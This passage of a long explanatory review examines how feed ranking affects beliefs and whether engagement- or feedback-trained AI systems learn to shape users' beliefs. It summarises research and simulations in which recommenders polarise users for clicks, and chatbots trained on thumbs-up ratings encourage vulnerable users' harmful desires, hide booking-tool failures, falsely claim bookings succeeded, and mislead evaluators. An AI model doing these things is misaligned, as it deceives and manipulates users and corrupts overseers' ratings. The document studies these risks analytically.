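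Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average, presumably because people were arguing. Replies were only 6.8% of all engagement, but X's formula gave them far more weight than likes. In Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says platforms misinterpret such reactions "as a kind of desire for more of that kind of content."

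The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers could analyse 961 acts of engagement from 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. They say their explanation still needs to be tested with an experiment. X may also have changed since the study. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X had adjusted its ranking after the study came out and now recommended about a tenth as much rage-inducing content. X has not published figures to support this, though the lower reply weight it released in the same month is consistent with his claim.

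Posts about the security of society were among those that X's ranking favoured most, just behind posts about following rules. This category would probably include a post calling for more police patrols, but it might also include one praising a city's low crime rate. The study measured the values that posts expressed, not whether they were alarming, so it can't establish that X's feed makes the world look more dangerous.

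### What Bluesky users write

Only one of these projects set out to test Gerbner's theory on feeds, and it measured people's language. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used 235 million posts from Bluesky, a social network where people can opt into feeds on a subject or for a community. They studied a news feed, a science feed, and Blacksky, a feed centred on Black users. For each feed, they matched tens of thousands of people who had engaged with it to similar people who never had, and compared how the two groups' writing changed.

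People who engaged with a feed moved towards its style and subjects in their own writing, which also became more formal. The researchers had predicted mainstreaming, where different people move towards a common way of writing, on the news and science feeds. They had predicted resonance on Blacksky, where the content is closer to users' own lives. The results broadly matched these predictions. The news and science feeds mainly affected formality and choice of topic, while Blacksky also affected how people expressed emotion and used pronouns. Making the predictions beforehand was an improvement on the approach of Gerbner's team, who often decided between the two ideas after seeing the data.

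The researchers did not assign anyone to a feed, however. They dated each person's exposure from the first time they liked, shared or otherwise engaged with a post from it. Someone who has just become interested in science may discover the science feed and start writing about science, even if the feed has no influence. The matching covered more than 500 features of people's earlier activity, but it can't account for an interest that had not yet appeared in their posts.

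People can also adopt the wording of posts in their feed without changing their beliefs. Denise could start using the phrase "suspicious male" from her neighbourhood app in her own posts and still think her street is as safe as ever.

### How many people seem hostile

The belief in this research closest to a mean world belief is an estimate of how many other people behave badly online. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 American adults in three studies. In the first, people read how earlier researchers had identified severely toxic comments on Reddit, then guessed what share of active accounts had posted at least one in 18 months. The average guess was 38%, and the true figure was 3.1%.

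People judged the amount of material from toxic accounts much more accurately. They estimated that these accounts wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, and the true figure was 33%. Their error about the number of toxic users is another case of selection neglect. By these figures, toxic accounts write about 16 times as much as other accounts on average. Anyone who assumes that all accounts write equally often will see a third of the comments coming from toxic accounts and conclude that a third of users are toxic.

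The size of the error depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. A comment counted as severely toxic if the software estimated that nine in ten people would see it that way. If five in ten were enough, 33% of accounts would qualify, and the average guess across all three studies (41%) would be only a little too high. But in a second study, people could recognise the comments that met the strict definition, so they had not simply misunderstood the question.

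In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 611 people either to learn the true figures or to read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the figures felt better and were less inclined to think that Americans' morals were declining, but they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general. This resembles the split between first-order cultivation effects, which concern people's estimates, and second-order effects, which concern attitudes such as mistrust. Correcting someone's estimate may not reduce their mistrust.

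The study doesn't show that ranked feeds cause the error. It didn't change anyone's feed, and people who spent more time on Reddit or on social media in general were not noticeably less accurate, although cultivation theory predicts that they would be. News coverage of online abuse could have given light users the same impression, but in that case feeds would not be its main source.

### Which studies measured beliefs about danger

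None of these experiments measured how common people thought crime was or how likely they thought they were to become a victim. The table lists what each study measured instead.

| Study | What it measured | Closest link to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Political attitudes and accounts followed | Crime was one of several issues in the priorities score |
| Guess and colleagues | Political attitudes and knowledge | None |
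| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party, and emotions | None (the emotions did not include fear) |
| Epstein and colleagues | Values expressed in posts | Ranking favoured posts about the security of society |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Political content shown to dummy accounts | None |
| Pal and colleagues | Language | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Estimates of how many people post harmful content, and views of other people | Trust and cynicism, which resemble the Mean World Index |

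The evidence that ranked feeds change perceived danger is therefore indirect. Surveys find a small correlation between social media use and beliefs, and experiments show that feeds can shift other attitudes. Researchers could run the missing experiment by repeating the X study and adding questions about the crime rate and people's own risk. They would need about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, whereas Benjamin's trial of crime alerts had 80. The effect on people's sense of their own risk could well be smaller than that, if the impersonal impact hypothesis is right.

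### How ranking changes what people write

All the feed experiments test ways of ranking existing posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they miss a second effect. Ranking gives some posts a much larger audience than others. People who post notice what does well and write more of it, so the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. He thinks this explains how ranking can seriously harm the information available to the public even when experiments find little effect on individual readers.

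An experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds would miss part of the ranking's effect if the ranking also changes what people post. In a hypothetical example, 5 of every 100 posts on Denise's neighbourhood app are about prowlers. The company then introduces a ranking that makes these posts twice as likely to appear as others, and their share of her feed rises to about 10%. Her neighbours see that prowler posts get replies and write more of them, until they make up 15 of every 100 posts. Prowler posts are now 26% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological feed. Researchers who randomly assign users to the two feeds will find a difference of 11 points, but the share in Denise's feed has risen by 21 points since before the ranking. The experiment misses the other 10 points because the ranking also increased the share of prowler posts in the comparison group's feed. Gerbner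 made the same complaint about television surveys.

Others had made parts of this argument earlier. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts the ranking had chosen than after reading posts from a chronological feed. The audit also noted that the Meta study could not measure changes in what people write. The political scientist Kevin Munger, commenting on the Meta studies, called the audience's influence on producers "by far the largest effect" of social media. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review, describes the likely motive, which is that people want attention and status and so repeat whatever the ranking rewards.

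There is better evidence for the incentive than for the response to it. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, in which attacks on the other party got far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. This gives politicians a reason to attack, but they may have other reasons, and the finding does not show that they attack more than they would without ranking. The Bluesky study is some evidence of a response, since people's writing moved towards the feeds they used, and people who reposted more tended to move further. The study doesn't show whether they wanted attention or were simply imitating what they read.

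A proper test would have to change the feed for whole communities, because people write for an audience, and changing the feed for only a few users doesn't change what that audience rewards. A neighbourhood app suits this test unusually well because most posts stay within one area. The company could turn ranking off in some towns for a year, leave it on in others, and compare how many posts about prowlers residents write.

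## The argument that an engagement-maximising system would learn to shape beliefs

The feed experiments measured how ranking affects people but mostly did not explain why it favours certain posts. Since about 2019, some AI researchers have argued that a system rewarded for clicks could learn to change its users' beliefs because doing so leads to more clicks. The argument depends on several premises, some of which hold much better than others for real products.

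### Side effects, means and intentions

Suppose Denise taps on crime stories out of curiosity, the recommender shows her more of them, and after a few weeks she is afraid to walk home. Her fear is a side effect if the system would have received as much reward had she stayed calm.

Recommenders have lasting effects that nobody planned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and the platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended.

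Now suppose that fear makes Denise tap more, and that training strengthens whatever behaviour of the system frightened her because it led to those extra taps. Her fear is then a means to reward, as learned belief shaping requires. Further training will tend to increase her fear, which it would have no particular tendency to do if the fear were only a side effect.

Researchers define intention in different ways, so it is harder to say whether the system also intends the change. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test based on behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent by guaranteeing the same outcome. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the process. He would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were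 going to pay anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still want to light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

The same test works for a recommender. Suppose it shows Denise three stories about break-ins, although she is more likely to tap on recipes. If something else were going to alarm her anyway, the recommender could show her recipes and do at least as well. By this test, it intended to alarm her. But if she is more likely to tap on break-ins than on recipes, recipes would not become a better choice for the recommender if something else were going to alarm her, so her alarm is a side effect.

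This test treats a means as intended if the system adapts to its circumstances, which a ranking model that no longer learns might not do. It could keep showing break-ins to people who are already frightened because it can't tell them apart from calm people. Their fear would help explain why training produced the model, but the model would fail the test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, instead require that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that calling behaviour intentional in this sense implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers.

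### Russell's warning and auto-induced distributional shift

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) traces the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible* (2019). According to the paper, Russell suggested that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items partly for their long-term influence on the user, and so change the user's interests and beliefs.

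Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, described a more general version of the problem. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, which for a recommender means its users and what they click on.

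A platform's users can become more nervous on average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nervous people tap on almost every crime story, while calm people have varied tastes that are hard to predict. A feed full of crime would drive calm people away, and the system's predictions would improve because mostly nervous people remained. A survey of current users couldn't show whether this had happened or the feed had frightened people, because the average user would be more nervous in both cases.

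Such shifts can also be desirable. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake, and fewer of the predicted collisions happen.

They also distinguish three meanings of "has an incentive" that people often confuse. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. An incentive to frighten Denise could be present but never pursued, because the recommender's training counts only the next click and not the later benefit.

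### From the item to the opinion to the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a causal diagram to show how a recommender could gain by changing a user's opinions. They start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both of them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Something that the records leave out must therefore affect what each of them does next. The diagram includes it as a hidden variable, and gives the system two routes to reward:

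item shown → click → reward

item shown → hidden opinion → later clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use the first route, finding items that suit the user's current tastes. The second route works by changing the user's opinions. The system never observes these opinions and doesn't need any concept of them. It only has to learn in training that certain sequences of items tend to precede more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the hidden variable could be Denise's taste for crime stories or her estimate of how many burglars there are.

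To analyse the diagram, they use a concept from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), *Agent Incentives*. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can affect its reward by way of that variable. The formal definition imagines changing the decision's effect on the variable while leaving its other effects alone. For Denise's opinion, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing items),

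expected reward with the opinion that some other item would have produced ≠ expected reward as things are

In the diagram, the incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward. If Denise's fear never affected her clicks, it would not be on such a path, and the definition would correctly exclude it as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender, for example, might get more clicks by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

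A path shows only that an incentive is possible. The definition also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The diagram would look the same whether frightening Denise got the app one extra click a year or one a minute.

### Two definitions of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans define both when a system could learn user tampering and when it has learned it. Tampering is learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions, meaning that it can affect them and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if items couldn't affect later opinions.

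The second definition is useful because it compares what the recommender shows Denise with what it would show her in a world where nothing could alarm her. If it would show her the same break-ins there, her alarm doesn't explain its choice, but if it would show her recipes, the effect on her opinions must explain it.

But the second definition covers more than manipulation. A recommender that holds back a gruesome story because it would put Denise off the app also behaves differently from its counterpart in the comparison world. So does one that introduces her to jazz and plays her more of it once she likes it. The test shows that the system's choices depend on its influence over the user, but someone still has to judge whether that influence is harmful. The test also requires retraining the system with users whose opinions it can't affect, which researchers can do in a simulator but not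 with real people.

### When it pays to alarm a calm user

Whether alarming items get more clicks than neutral ones can depend on how many items the clicks are counted over. Suppose a calm user clicks on neutral items with probability 0.4 and on alarming items with probability 0.2. After seeing three alarming items, the user becomes alarmed, stays that way, and clicks on alarming items with probability 0.6. The table compares a system that shows only neutral items with one that shows only alarming items.

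| Items shown | Expected clicks, neutral items only | Expected clicks, alarming items only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 16.8 |

Alarming a calm user lowers the total number of clicks at first, makes no difference to the total by the sixth item, and raises it after that. A system that maximises only the next click will never alarm a calm user, because doing so yields an average of 0.2 clicks on that item, compared with 0.4 otherwise.

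With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, the totals are

neutral items only: 0.4 ÷ (1 − γ)

alarming items only: (0.2 + 0.4γ³) ÷ (1 − γ)

Alarming the user gives the larger total when γ³ is more than 0.5, which means γ is above about 0.79. When γ is 0.9, the first total is 4.0 and the second is about 4.9. If items couldn't alarm anyone, alarming items would always get 0.2 and the system would never show them. A system that learned this strategy would therefore be exploiting tampering under the second definition.

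If alarmed users sometimes quit the app for good and calm users never do, a system with a discount factor of 0.9 gains from alarming a user only when alarmed users quit at a rate below about 3% per item. At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.5%, because a system with a longer horizon counts more of the future clicks it loses when a user quits. Lengthening the horizon can therefore make a system more likely to alarm people who will stay and less likely to alarm people who might leave.

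### The premises of the argument

The full argument has five premises:

1. Showing people items changes their beliefs.
2. The changed beliefs raise later engagement.
3. Training credits reward over a long enough horizon.
4. Training finds the strategy.
5. No cheaper strategy does as well.

The example assumes that items alarm people, that alarmed people click more, and that the system has nothing better to show. Any of these assumptions could be false in a real product, as could the premises about training.

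### How quickly beliefs change and whether the change pays

The Italian television study is good evidence that the information people receive can change their concern about crime, and the X experiment found that ranking can change people's priorities. Neither change happened within three items. Benjamin's participants received alerts for five days without becoming significantly more afraid.

The slower the change, the further ahead the system must take future items into account to gain from alarming the user. If alarming the user takes k items instead of three, and the other numbers stay the same, the system gains from it only after 2k items and only if γᵏ is more than 0.5.

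| Alarming items needed | Pays after | Discount factor must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 items | 0.79 |
| 30 | 60 items | 0.977 |
| 300 | 600 items | 0.998 |

The example assumes that the change is sudden. If the chance of a click on an alarming item rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over 30 items, the system would break even after about 30 items instead of 60. On the other hand, Denise's fear might fade as she walks home night after night without incident, and the system would have to keep showing her alarming items to renew it. If beliefs about danger change over years, as cultivation theory holds, a system would need a very long horizon for changing them to be a good strategy, though it could still change them as a side effect.

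The evidence that fear increases use is mixed. People who were distressed after one attack followed coverage of the next more closely, but fear words in headlines slightly reduced clicks, and many people avoid upsetting news. A personalised system could still use fear to increase use even if this works only on some people, provided it can identify them before it drives the others away.

### Horizons in deployed recommenders

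Published work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning with a long horizon is still unusual in large recommenders, although companies publish only part of what they do. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes its deployment at this scale as scarce. The Pinterest team tested a reinforcement learning system on 40 million users of a video feed, and the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.8%. The system counted reward only within a single session, with a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward ten items ahead had about 6% of the weight of an immediate one. That discount factor is just below the 0.79 in the example, so a system with this setting and the example's click rates would leave a calm user calm.

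Reinforcement learning systems don't always optimise long-term reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning to match the scores of an existing ranking model instead. The paper's own system, which recommends music, does look ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9 within each session. With the click rates in the example, that would be enough to make alarm the better strategy in any session of eight items or more. But the researchers tested the system on recorded data, not by having it choose songs for real listeners.

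*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of the relationship between each viewer and each creator. Kuaishou tested the system on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Daily time on the app rose by 0.083%, and weekly retention, the share of people who come back, rose by 0.021%. At least one large feed has therefore already been optimised for results well beyond a single visit, as the argument assumes.

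Other companies want people to return but find it hard to train on returns directly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that return visits to Pinterest are rare compared with clicks, come late, and could have many causes besides a particular recommendation. The team looked instead for behaviour within a session that predicts later returns. Among people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% started using it on at least three days a week. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth were good signs that someone was about to do this, while skimming a lot of items was often a bad sign.

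Pinterest now rewards such behaviour in its home feed, search, related items and notifications. This has some of the effect of optimising over a long horizon, although the model counts only what happens in the current session. If a news app did the same and its frightened readers explored more deeply, the app would reward fear, even if deep exploration and returning were linked only because they had a common cause. Wang and colleagues describe the link between longer sessions and faster returns, which is part of their evidence, as observational rather than causal.

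### Selection by A/B tests and retraining

Companies also choose between models, and they can judge them by results over a longer period than any of the models optimises for. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the version that does better. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group. The new version raised clicks on items that people came back to, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day.

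Suppose a company tests two versions of its system, both trained only to predict the next click, and one happens to show more alarming items. With the numbers in the first table, the alarming version is behind after three items and ahead after ten, so the company will keep it only if the test runs long enough. The longer test selects for effects on later clicks, even though neither model was trained to predict anything beyond the next one. This happens because each person stays with one version throughout, so any later clicks that result from the alarm are credited to the version that caused it.

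Krueger and colleagues studied a computational process of this kind called population-based training, in which many copies of a model learn at the same time and the program periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. In simple tests, this process led models trained to maximise only immediate reward to give up reward now for more later, which they rarely did without it. Extending the result to A/B tests is an inference, and product teams compare far fewer versions. Even 20 tests, each between two versions, can select only one of about a million combinations of settings, whereas training can adjust millions of numbers separately. A/B tests could plausibly lead a company to show more content about local crime, but they are much less likely to produce a detailed strategy for frightening one particular person.

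Retraining can have a similar effect by a different route. Suppose a recommender can't tell calm users from alarmed ones, and 80% of the alarming items in its records went to people who were already alarmed. In those records, alarming items have an average click rate of

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

This is higher than the 0.4 for neutral items. When the company retrains the model on these records, it will show alarming items to everyone, including calm people, who will then become alarmed. The model optimises only for the next click, and its estimate of how calm people will respond is wrong. Krueger and colleagues describe the same kind of error in a learner that attributes the results of similar past actions to its present action. A recommender that uses each person's click history would make this error less often, because the history helps to distinguish calm people from alarmed ones.

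### Whether training would find the strategy

A system can learn that showing three alarming items in a row leads to more clicks only if it sometimes does so. If it tries an alarming item at random one time in ten, about one in every thousand sets of three will be all alarming, which is often enough for a system with millions of users to learn from. If alarming someone takes 30 items in a row and clicks don't rise until the last one, random trials will essentially never produce the sequence. A gradual change is easier to find because a few extra alarming items already bring a small gain, which the system can build on.

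Some people seek out alarming items, so real feeds contain long runs of them that no system planned. A system trained on records of these feeds could learn that such runs lead to more clicks. But the people who seek them out may already have been frightened, in which case the records exaggerate the effect of the same run on a calm person.

Many companies train and test such systems in simulators, partly to avoid experimenting on real users. According to *SaFRO* (2026), a study of Kuaishou's video search, simulators are common and necessary because true long-term retention is impossible to observe in recorded data. A system can learn only about effects that its simulator includes. Ben Ayed and colleagues built their simulator from a model that predicts a person's next response from their established interests and recent activity. It could reproduce the effect of a run of alarming items within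 a session, if the records show such an effect, but it does not simulate a slow change in someone's beliefs over a year.

Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons a system may not act on an incentive. Training can also settle on a strategy that is better than any small variation on it but worse than a very different one. In the example, showing only neutral items is such a strategy, because swapping one or two of them for alarming items always loses clicks. The small gains in Kuaishou's test suggest that limited data could be a serious obstacle too. The system was designed to raise long-term use but improved weekly retention by only 0.021%, so the effect of any one person's beliefs on whether they return must be very hard to detect.

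### Cheaper ways to earn the same clicks

The example gives the system a choice between neutral items with a click rate of 0.4 and a strategy that eventually reaches 0.6, but a real feed has millions of other items. If the system found ordinary items that a calm user clicks on with a probability of 0.5, alarming the user would be the better strategy only after 12 items, and only with a discount factor above about 0.91. If it found some with a probability of 0.6, alarming the user would never be the better strategy. A system that is better at matching items to people's existing tastes therefore has less incentive to change those tastes. An app can also increase use without needing to change anyone's beliefs about the world, through cliffhangers, notifications or videos that start automatically.

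Training can produce a harmful strategy even when a harmless one would earn as much reward. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that can either match a viewer's taste or show addictive videos. Both strategies always get the viewer to watch, so both are optimal and the reward does not favour the harmless one. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the system kept learning to tamper, although a crude strategy without deliberate tampering earned about as much.

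The premise is therefore stricter than the argument needs. Belief shaping becomes unlikely if another strategy clearly produces more engagement and training can find it. If the two produce about the same engagement, the result depends on details of training, such as where the system starts and what it happens to try first.

### Systems that gain by controlling what people observe

An engagement-maximising system gains from changing a person's beliefs if the change leads to more clicks. A related problem arises when people reward a system according to how well they think it has done. The reward then depends directly on what they believe about the world, so the system can gain by affecting the evidence for those beliefs.

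*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how a system can learn to mislead the people who judge it during reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training rewards the kind they prefer. If people see only part of what happened, training rewards what looks best to them. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A visible error gets a poor rating. If there is no message, the person can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never attempted it. Unless the person is suspicious enough of a log with no error message, the assistant learns to hide the errors.

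Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means earning a better rating by making people overestimate the results. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the system sacrifices too much to give people a more accurate view of its work. They prove, for a simple class of cases, that the policy that looks best to people must have at least one of these faults if it is not actually optimal and an optimal policy does not look best.

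Suppose Denise's landlord installs cameras, and a company uses her ratings to train the assistant that runs them. A camera fails one night, and she gives the night a good rating because she received no alerts. An assistant that hides such faults will score well, but she will come to believe that her street is better protected than it is. This is called deceptive inflation. An assistant that sends her 40 messages a night to prove that the cameras are working wastes her time, which is called overjustification. A system that depends on her approval may gain by reassuring her, whereas one that depends on her clicks may gain by alarming her.

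The model assumes that what people observe depends only on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions. This limits how well it applies to curating systems. Lang and colleagues mention, but do not address, a system that manages someone's investments and falsely reports that they are growing. A feed or a chatbot affects what people observe with everything it shows them, so it has at least as much opportunity to mislead them.

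A system can also have reasons to limit what people see when it shares their goals completely. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study an assistant with exactly the same reward as the person it helps. They call an action observation-interfering if it leaves the person with less information than another available action that has the same effects on everything else. They identify three incentives for it:

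- **Communicating something the assistant knows.** An assistant that can only pass on or hold back police alerts might hold back all the minor ones, so that Denise learns to treat any alert as a reason to take a taxi.
- **Learning what the person wants.** It might hide the crime figures for two routes home to find out whether she otherwise prefers the shorter one or the better-lit one. This incentive disappears if she can simply tell it.
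- **Preventing mistakes.** If she makes worse choices when she has more to consider, it might show her less.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge similarly knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation, but Denise doesn't know how her feed selects what she sees. Someone who discovered that it was hiding reports from her would also need to know how hiding them affected its reward before concluding that the reward conflicted with her interests.

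## Experiments in which trained systems learned to change their users

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems would learn in training to change people comes from simulations, because an experiment that worked on real people would harm some of them. Researchers train a system on simulated users and check whether it learns to change them for reward. Since the researchers also decide how the simulated users respond, these experiments can show what a system does with a given influence over people, but not whether it would have that influence over Denise.

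### A news site that changed its audience

Krueger and colleagues saw population-based training produce far-sighted behaviour in simple tests, including a game where a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Copies of the program that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier choices, so they replaced the others.

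The researchers then simulated a news site with several types of user and several types of article. The recommender tried to predict which type of article each visitor would click on and put that type at the top. Two rules made the audience change. Seeing a topic at the top always increased that type of user's interest in it, and users came back more often the more the top article interested them.

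With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, it had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

The simulation's rules guaranteed that the audience would change under either kind of training, so the result measures only how much more it changed under population-based training. Population-based training produced more change than ordinary training only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate, and it produced less change below that level. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can act on such an incentive, but the simulation can't show how large the effect would be on a real site.

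Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each copy to a different simulated audience at every step, so it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

### Polarising users before satisfying them

The recommender in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans was designed to look ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each of five users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each recommendation was an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

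The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Its only information was what it had shown a user and what the user had clicked on. With left-wing users, it inferred their politics from their clicks during roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom nothing could polarise, got recommendations that fitted their original tastes. The strategy also carried over to four users who had not been part of the training.

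A rough calculation shows why the detour increases clicks. If the recommender shows the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles, the expected total is 12 clicks from 30 recommendations. If eight right-wing articles are enough to push this user to the 75% limit, the expected total rises to 17.3, with 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22. The detour would still increase clicks if it took 16 right-wing articles, but not if it took 17.

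The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more polarised when shown opposing articles, so the experiment is not evidence that people respond this way. They based this response on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, and described their version as greatly simplified. If opposing articles had made the simulated users more moderate, this strategy would have lost clicks.

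They also chose simple Q-learning because it is certain to find the best strategy eventually, whereas the deep learning versions used in industry might end up with a worse one. The experiment therefore shows that tampering was a very good strategy in this small world, but it doesn't show that a commercial system would find that strategy in a large one.

The crude strategy, which earned about as much reward as the trained recommender, picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the one with the best click rate. About three of those ten articles would have come from the opposing side, so this strategy also polarised users a little by accident. This weakens the evidence that the recommender could have earned as much reward without changing its users.

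### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots rather than recommenders. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, training made the kinds of reply that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely. The table shows the four settings.

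| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | An answer to a political question | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

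Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well in most of these settings, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, gave similar results.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. This is especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would value hard truths, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others appeared independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving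 everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this without being told that anyone was gullible, as long as something else in the background descriptions distinguished the two groups.

Similarly, a feed could learn to show alarming posts only to the people they attract. But the experiment's background descriptions made the two groups easy to distinguish, and a viewing history may reveal much less.

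Williams and colleagues also asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the conversation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer, so it is weak evidence about what the chatbot was trying to do.

The conversations had only one or two exchanges. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. A chatbot can apparently learn to manipulate people without a long training horizon if those people reward it within the same conversation. Changing someone's beliefs over a year is much harder to learn, and the experiment did not test it.

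### The failed booking and the weather

The booking setting is a small example of a system learning to influence what someone thinks about the outside world. The user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the chatbot mentions the error, the user tends to give it a thumbs-down.

The chatbot learned several ways around this in training. It could falsely say that the booking had gone through, or keep asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book. It could also try to talk the user out of the trip, in one example by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

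Suppose Denise asks such an assistant for a coach ticket to Cleveland, and the booking fails. The assistant then asks whether she really wants to travel with snow on the way. If she decides to stay at home, she no longer needs the ticket and has no reason to be annoyed that the booking failed. She may even be grateful for the warning. The assistant has avoided a bad rating by making the journey seem less attractive, and perhaps more dangerous.

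Snow may well be forecast, and Denise could check and find the reply accurate. The reply still misleads her, because the assistant would not have mentioned the weather if the booking had worked. This resembles the feed of true break-in reports, except that the assistant picks one fact when it is useful.

The example fits the definition of learned belief shaping quite well, because no designer wrote the strategy and it earned a better rating by changing how the user saw the trip. But the user was a language model with no real trip to cancel, and another language model decided which replies counted as attempts to discourage the booking. The researchers did not measure whether the simulated user came to expect worse weather. Asking about the weather might have worked just by changing the subject.

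### Why safety training and filters did not remove the behaviour

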